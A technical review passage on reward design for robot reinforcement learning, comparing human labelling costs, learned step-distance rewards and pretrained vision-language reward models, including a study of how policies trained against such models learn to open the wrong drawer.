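| Query | Choose one of five final states | Choose the better of two clips |
| Number of queries | 100 (one for balancing) | 750 |
| Information per query | Up to 2.3 bits | About 1 bit |
| Learning algorithm | Off-policy | On-policy |

Distance learning was faster and ended with better performance on every task except Hopper, the one-legged robot. It also used less label information, even allowing for the different query types, since 100 choices among five states carry at most about 232 bits, compared with about 750 for the clips. But the off-policy algorithm could account for much of the faster learning. The program also always chose the state furthest forward. In Christiano and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, people's answers were usually between half as useful as a program's and equally useful.

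Clips can also show things that a final frame can't. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a picture of it standing upright afterwards would not show that it had flipped.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that single frames can be easier to compare than whole attempts. But Christiano and colleagues found that learning an entire reward took significantly more comparisons with single frames than with clips. Hartikainen and colleagues could use single frames because a choice only had to identify the goal.

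### What the labels cost

The number of labels is a poor measure of human effort, because taking a photograph involves arranging the scene, while answering a question takes only a button press. Suppose a photograph takes 30 seconds and a press takes 5. Five seconds is realistic, since Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, although choosing among eleven images may take longer. The bookshelf figures come from the VICE-RAQ experiment by Singh and colleagues.

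| Method and task | Labels | Time spent labelling | Robot time | Person on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE, valve | 20 photographs | 10 minutes | 8 hours | Not for labels |
| Dynamical distances, valve | 10 presses | 50 seconds | 8 hours | First 4 hours |
| VICE-RAQ, bookshelf | 80 photographs and 75 presses | 46 minutes | 3 hours | All 3 hours |

The two valve rows are comparable, and there the choices save about nine minutes of labelling in an eight-hour run. The bookshelf is a different and probably harder task, so its row doesn't show that VICE-RAQ is wasteful.

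Being on call can easily take more of the person's time than that. If each interruption takes them away from other work for more than 55 seconds, ten presses take more of their time than 20 photographs. At two minutes per interruption, the presses would take about 21 minutes on the valve task and about 196 minutes on the bookshelf task. The bookshelf total is longer than the run itself, so the person would lose less time by staying with the robot throughout.

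Success images can also take much less than 30 seconds each, for example when an operator records them with HIL-SERL's button. At 2.5 seconds per image, 20 images would take as long as ten presses. If someone has to put the mug back after every attempt, 200 resets at 5 seconds each take about 17 minutes, which is longer than collecting either kind of label for the valve.

Choosing pictures is therefore most attractive when the finished state is hard to arrange by hand or the person is somewhere else, because a person can choose a picture of a valve without touching it. For a mug and a coaster, it will often be more convenient to take the photographs in one sitting and then leave the robot alone.

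### Turning failures into practice

*Hindsight relabelling* gets training data from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. If the robot was supposed to put the mug on the coaster but set it down 10 cm to the left, the software stores the attempt again as a success at putting the mug there. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it can learn from many such attempts how to reach different positions, including the coaster.

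Hindsight relabelling usually gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal. That requires a test of whether two states match, which is easy for positions and difficult for images. On Hartikainen and colleagues' simulated valve, hindsight relabelling succeeded when a few numbers described the state but failed with images, while dynamical distances succeeded with both. Earlier successes with relabelling had often used goals of three numbers, such as an object's position, whereas a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. A person who chooses those three numbers is already specifying what matters.

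Robots can also practise on *imagined goals*, images generated by a model trained on what the robot has seen. This gives the robot more goals to practise without requiring more photographs. But someone still has to provide the real goal after practice, and an imagined image may show a useless or impossible arrangement.

### Steps-to-go rewards since 2025

Newer methods often learn distances from recordings of successful attempts. These recordings show both how to make progress and where the task ends, but someone has to produce them.

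Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of video frames. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is

(v − u) / (T − 1)

The predicted distance from one frame to another frame, v, is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. A video played backwards thus provides examples of losing progress, even though every recorded attempt succeeded. Training also favours pairs of frames that are close together, so that the network detects small changes. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one.

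With 100 videos per task, the method reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks within 200,000 steps. It also beat the simulator's hand-designed reward on nine tasks. Without the backward pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where the robot often failed to grasp an object, because the network overestimated the progress of failed grasps.

However, these results also relied on a binary success signal from the simulator. When Liu and colleagues removed it, no attempt succeeded within 200,000 steps, although the robot learned parts of the tasks. The distances guided the robot toward the goal, but it still needed to know when it had finished. Liu and colleagues suggest getting this signal from human annotation or a vision-language model. A success classifier trained on human-labelled images could also provide it, and the distances would supply the guidance toward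 the goal that the classifier lacks.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, get the success signal from the distance itself. They fine-tune a vision-language model on recordings of people steering robots, each with a written instruction. The model learns to choose actions and to predict the number of steps left until the robot has carried out the instruction. If d is the predicted number of steps, the reward for a step is

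r = d(before) − d(after)

Moving the mug from 10 steps away to 7 gives a reward of 3, and letting it slip back to 12 gives −5. Without discounting, moving it back and forth earns nothing extra, as is also the case when the reward is the change in the predicted chance of success. An attempt counts as a success once d falls below a small threshold.

They found this threshold significantly more reliable than training the same model to classify success directly. One likely reason is that only the last moments of a recording show success, whereas every frame can be labelled with the number of steps left. This is a serious argument against classifiers when many full recordings are available, but it doesn't apply to 80 photographs of a mug on a coaster, because they contain no step counts.

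About 20 hours of practice raised the success rate of real robot arms at pushing blocks together from about 62% to about 87%. The software chose the instructions, assigned the rewards and detected success. One person looked after three or four robots, stepping in when a block fell off the table or a robot had not shuffled its blocks for five minutes. In another test, two robots that had trained only with blocks practised pushing a toy banana for about eight hours, and their success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

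Self-supervised rewards save labels during practice, but they depend on a great deal of earlier work. The simulated version of the block data set alone contains 181,020 recordings by people. The model can also fail where the cameras don't show success. In a simulated insertion task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of its socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a bonus based on the simulator's true state. Success rates could also fall when they continued training past its best point. They attribute this to over-optimising the learned reward, which resembles classifier exploitation, but they leave the exact cause open.

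| Method | Source of the distances | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical distances | The robot's own rollouts | Ten human choices |
| *TimeRewarder* | 100 successful videos per task | The same videos and a success signal |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Recordings of people steering robots | Written instructions |

*Contrastive learning* trains a network, without counting steps, to distinguish states that came later in the same rollout from states picked at random. The network's score therefore reflects how likely the robot is to get from one state to another. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that one such method, from 2022, amounts to a form of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Here too, the rollouts provide the training labels, but a person still has to specify the goal.

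### Where distances mislead

A reward based on distance to one goal image has the same weakness as any other single-image reward. If the image shows a book in the left slot, a book in the right slot is many steps away, because the robot would have to take it out and move it. One remedy would be to keep several chosen images and use the distance to the nearest, but someone would have to choose each extra image.

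The distance also depends on everything in the picture, including details that don't matter. Suppose the arm is on the left in the goal image. With the mug on the coaster and the arm on the right, the robot might need eight more steps to match the picture. With the mug just off the coaster and the arm on the left, it might need only three. The near-miss would get a reward of −3 and the real success −8. A classifier trained on varied success images can learn to ignore the arm's position.

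Changes the robot can't cause, such as changes in lighting, are harder still. Two frames from the same rollout nearly always have the same lighting, so the training data contain no distances between a morning image and an evening one. A goal chosen in the morning could produce unreliable rewards by the evening. Choosing a new goal from recent attempts would help, which is a reason to keep asking occasional questions after the robot has learned the task.

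Irreversible steps, such as a mug falling off the table, leave the same gap in the data as the trap. Successful recordings have this gap too. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that demonstrations may not show the failures a robot gets into or how to recover from them. They suggest also training the distance model on labelled policy rollouts, which would require some labelling again.

Some tasks include states that look the same but are at different distances from the end. In Liu and colleagues' example, a robot reaches towards a drawer to open it, puts something inside and later draws its hand back through the same position. The robot is four steps from the end on the first pass and one step from the end on the second. A network given single frames learns the average, 2.5, so the reward is wrong both times. Giving the network several recent frames would let it distinguish the two passes.

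## Pretrained reward models in place of labels for each task

Every reward described so far has needed data made for the task, such as 80 photographs, ten choices or 100 successful videos. A pretrained reward model needs only a video of the attempt and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster". It was trained earlier, mostly on other tasks and often on other robots. If its scores are good enough, a person can start a new task by typing an instruction.

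Most of these models build on a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images, video and text. The network takes the video frames and the instruction and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A reward model turns those probabilities, or the network's internal features, into a score for the attempt.

### Scoring videos without reward training

One method is to have the model write down how complete the task is in each frame, as a percentage. Generative Value Learning (GVL) does this with the frames in shuffled order, so that the model can't simply write rising numbers. It works much better with some commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understand the videos but are bad at producing numbers. Their method gives the model a video and a statement that it shows a robot completing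 the task, then reads off the probability that the next word is "True". The reward for the video up to frame t is

r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

On 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with instructions from other tasks. The reward therefore depends strongly on the instruction, but a probability threshold of 50% would reject a typical success.

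The score also depends on the prompt's format. For one 8-billion-parameter model, adding the usual chat formatting reduced the correlation between the score and frame order from 0.95 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that a visible apple makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

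To test success detection, they used *ROC-AUC*, which measures how well a score separates successes from failures without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The test compared 150 successes with 129 failures, for 19,350 pairs.

| Method | Reward training | ROC-AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
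|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | None | 0.965 | about 680 |
| TOPReward, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.939 | about 1,180 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | Over a million recordings | 0.930 | about 1,350 |
| GVL, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.728 | about 5,260 |

TOPReward's score in this test was more complicated than r_t. It added the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" during the video to its preference for "Yes" over "No" at the end, after both parts were standardised using the mean and spread of all the test episodes. A robot that is still practising doesn't have those figures, though an engineer could estimate them from earlier attempts. The method also used some labels, because Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" by comparing known successes with known failures.

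TOPReward used its scores to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations when training a policy by imitation, but did not test them in online reinforcement learning. Over six real tasks, the total for completed subtasks rose from about 29 to 41 out of 60. This shows that TOPReward's scores contain useful information, but imitation doesn't train a policy to exploit errors in them, as online reinforcement learning can.

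### Learning from comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* concentrates the labelling effort in one large data set. Its model learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It has separate outputs for progress, success and which of two videos is better.

Progress labels are easy to produce for a successful demonstration, where frame 40 of 100 gets a label of 0.4. They are harder to define for a failure in which the robot lifts the mug, drops it and starts again. Comparisons avoid this difficulty because a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task, however far the failed attempt got. The software also pairs videos that match an instruction with videos of other tasks, and forward videos with partly reversed ones.

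Nobody had to judge these pairs by hand, but the developers watched ten videos from each data source to mark when the task was actually complete, which took at most two minutes per source. The recordings also took a great deal of human work to make, and some came with progress scores that people had assigned.

The developers measured ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On recordings outside the training data, tau was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order.

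TOPReward had a tau of only 0.13 on the same test, although Chen and colleagues found it slightly better than Robometer at detecting success. The two papers used different videos and measures, and in each paper the authors' own method came first. Prompt formatting could explain part of the gap. A test on the robot's own videos would be a better guide than either ranking.

### False positives during practice

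Robometer also compares its reward model with RoboReward, another vision-language model trained on robot recordings, which scores each attempt from 1 to 5. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm started with π₀, a pretrained policy that follows written instructions and succeeded 20% of the time. The reward model decided when an attempt had succeeded, and a person only reset the scene. The table shows the results of about 45 minutes of practice, with final success rates measured over 20 trials.

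| Reward model | Real successes detected | False positives | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Only 12% of the successes RoboReward detected were real. In many of the others, the robot had moved the wrong object. None of Robometer's 18 detections were false, but with so few, the true share of false detections could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

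It is surprising that the policy trained with RoboReward improved at all. One explanation is that an inaccurate reward can still raise the success rate if it favours successes over the most common failures. But such a reward may also reinforce other failures.

The second task was to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, and the software then moved on to the lid.

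### More successes and more wrong drawers

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of HIL-SERL, tested whether a reward model that looks accurate on recorded attempts stays reliable when a policy trains against it. In their main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

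The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts, followed by a test of 512 attempts. The simulator measured the outcomes, so a reward model's errors could not affect the evaluation. As a control, some runs used the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
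|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer and control training three more times each. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11.6 points. Because both groups had the same initial policy, learning algorithm and amount of practice, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

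The effect also appeared on a real arm, where Luo and colleagues ran three policies from each group without further training, for a total of 120 trials per group. The initial policy pulled the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies and 10.0% for the control policies. The success rates were 10.8% for the initial policy, 17.5% for Robometer and 20.0% for the control, so an engineer who looked only at success would have concluded that Robometer improved the policy.

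Robometer's published recipe for online learning had the same problem. It subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the predicted chance of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this success test to 4,464 attempts from an experiment in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that determine its movements. The test was positive for 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and under 2% of other failures.

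It also fired earlier on the wrong drawer (step 236 on average) than on real successes (step 295). Since each step reduces the total reward, opening the wrong drawer could earn more than opening the right one. In three full training runs with this recipe, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1.

### Why the accuracy test missed the problem

Robometer's ROC-AUC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good. But this figure averages over two kinds of failure. Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.914, but it barely separated them from wrong-object failures, with 0.539. Only 72 of the 424 failures were of the second kind, so

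0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The many easy failures therefore hid the poor result on the wrong drawer.

The success rate rose because most of the initial policy's failures scored even lower than the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for this penalty, the probability of each attempt is its initial probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

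The calculation below uses Robometer's average scores, with 1/β set to 2. It treats all attempts with the same outcome as having the same score.

| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Successes score highest, but wrong-object failures also become more common, because both replace low-scoring failures. VICE would add the new wrong-drawer attempts to its negatives and lower their reward, but a frozen reward model keeps rewarding them.

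Robometer detected that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). With "pick up the cup", both kinds of attempt scored below 0.02. Robometer may have made no false positives on the bowl task because a bowl looks different from the other objects in a dish rack, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position.

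Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one position, and when the decoy was almost the same red, position affected the score more than which cube the robot had used. They predicted in advance that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often only if the near-red decoy always stood in the higher-scoring position. The rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the two others. Each result comes from three training runs with Robometer.

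### Testing the reward on the initial policy

The explanation leads to a test that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score every attempt with the reward model.
3. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

On the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt, but on the stacking task they mainly replaced correct stacks, because the policy chose a cube by its position. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if they score higher than the attempts they could replace. This test correctly predicted the result in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

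The test used between 120 and 512 attempts. If a person needs ten seconds to label each video, 120 videos take 20 minutes. HIL-SERL's operators can collect all the images for a small classifier in about five minutes. A small classifier needs testing too, but an engineer who wants to know what a pretrained model will reinforce still needs labels. The engineer also has to think of the relevant kind of failure before labelling it.

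Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the video again and has Robometer score it. Pulling the upper drawer then earns little reward, because the drawer looks untouched. Over three runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, similar to the results with the true reward. Rendering the video again without moving anything did not help. Policies trained this way also worked on the real arm, where they pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

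### Which failures to label

Further training on labelled failures can also improve a pretrained model. *The Right Kind of Wrong* compares four sources of failures for Robometer on five real tasks. The last column shows how many recordings per task went into the reward models later used for reinforcement learning.

| Source | Work to collect | Labels | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot motions | Guide the arm, reset the scene and replay the motion | Person | 5 |
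| Policy rollouts | Run the policy on the robot | Person | 10 |
| Videos of people | Act out the failures by hand | Person | 10 |
| Simulation | Build each scene once, then generate failures | Automatic | 10 |

With five recordings per task from each source, the hand-guided motions improved Robometer most. For ranking attempts, videos of people were the second most useful source, ahead of policy rollouts, even though the videos show hands instead of a robot arm.

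This comparison leaves out the work of collecting the data. A hand-guided recording takes roughly twice as much work to collect as a rollout, so five recordings take about as much work as the ten rollouts that matched them in the tests on recorded attempts. The rollouts need twice as many labels, but an operator has to invent and perform the failures for the hand-guided recordings.

The study tested the adapted models in reinforcement learning on lid removal, pouring and cup stacking. After training, the average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted models. The highest rate came from the hand-guided motions, but each average covers 60 trials, so the best and worst sources differ by only eight successes. The advantage over the original model is larger, though much of it comes from cup stacking, where the original model failed.

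The researchers needed labels to choose their reward models, in addition to a person's verdict on each attempt during practice. They tested the models on 250 labelled attempts to decide how many recordings to use from each source. That is ten times as many as the 25 hand-guided recordings used to train the best model.

Those 250 attempts came from two policies other than π₀, the policy trained later. Policy rollouts may therefore have looked less useful than they are, since their main advantage is that they show the learner's own mistakes. The tests on recorded attempts also predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with the final success rate was 0.40 for ranking and 0.24 for ROC-AUC. With so few combinations, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

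People labelled the study's rollouts, so successful ones were not used as negatives, whereas in VICE they are. But the study collected its rollouts once, before reinforcement learning, so they can't include mistakes that the policy learned later, as VICE's negatives can. Labelling a few new rollouts at intervals during training would combine accurate labels with recent behaviour, but it would take more of the labellers' time.

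### A small classifier against Robometer

Luo and colleagues compared Robometer directly with a small classifier for the drawer task. The classifier had one weight for each of 256 image features from the policy's own camera network. It learned from 384 attempts, of which the simulator labelled 91 as successful. Most came from earlier policies, including some trained on learned rewards, so the data could include the failures that such rewards encourage.

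All runs below started from a second policy that already had some training with RoboReward and Robometer. It succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 16.6%.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Small classifier | 6 | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Robometer × small classifier | 5 | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |
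| True drawer opening, rewarded at each step | 3 | +13.3 points | −1.6 points |

The small classifier did about as well as the true reward, and multiplying its score by Robometer's did not help. The gap between the classifier and Robometer was much wider in the restricted experiment with 24 noise patterns. In two runs with one of the learning algorithms, Robometer reduced successes out of 64 from 12 and 10 to 4 each, and the policy opened the wrong drawer more than 50 times. With the small classifier, the policy succeeded 55 and 53 times and had no wrong-object failures.

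This is good evidence that a few hundred labels for the right task can be more useful than a million recordings of other tasks. But it comes from one simulated drawer task with perfect labels. At ten seconds per attempt, a person would need about an hour to label 384 attempts and would make some mistakes. The classifier would also be useless for a different task, while Robometer only needs a new instruction.

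### When to train a small classifier

A small classifier is most useful when success depends on a small visual difference, such as whether a memory card is fully inserted. Robometer's success training excludes frames just before completion because they are often ambiguous. Chen and colleagues report that TOPReward is weak on precise alignment and small objects. In a test on seven real tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures on average and accepted 70% of successes. For folding a towel, the figures were 54% and 56%, little better than guessing.

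A small classifier can also use a close-up view, cropped from a fixed camera or taken from the wrist. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Robometer received only the view from an external camera. But moving the camera may mean collecting new images for the classifier, while a pretrained model's training data already covers many viewpoints.

Speed matters if the reward has to end an attempt immediately. A small classifier like PAKT's is fast enough for this. TOPReward needs a separate pass through a model with billions of parameters for each point it scores in the video. Robometer's developers calculated rewards in the background, after storing the robot's experience, so that the model wouldn't delay practice. This works for rewards that the learning algorithm uses later, but it can't stop the robot at the moment of success.

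A small classifier is also quicker to correct, since it can be retrained with a few new examples. Adapting Robometer to about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and successes took eight hours on one graphics processor. Adapting it to a few dozen recordings is much faster, though each new version needs testing.

These advantages easily justify five minutes of recording for a robot that inserts the same memory card all day. But if a robot has 100 household tasks, the recordings alone would take more than eight hours, and each change of camera or room could require new ones. A pretrained model is more attractive for such a robot, particularly if occasionally getting the wrong object does little harm.

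Pretrained models can also provide guidance before the first success, which a yes/no classifier can't. On two simulated tasks, policies rewarded by a version of Robometer trained only on related simulated tasks needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as policies given a true yes/no reward. Adding Robometer's score to the small classifier didn't help on the drawer task, but that policy already succeeded in almost a quarter of its attempts. The combination may be more useful for a policy that almost never succeeds.
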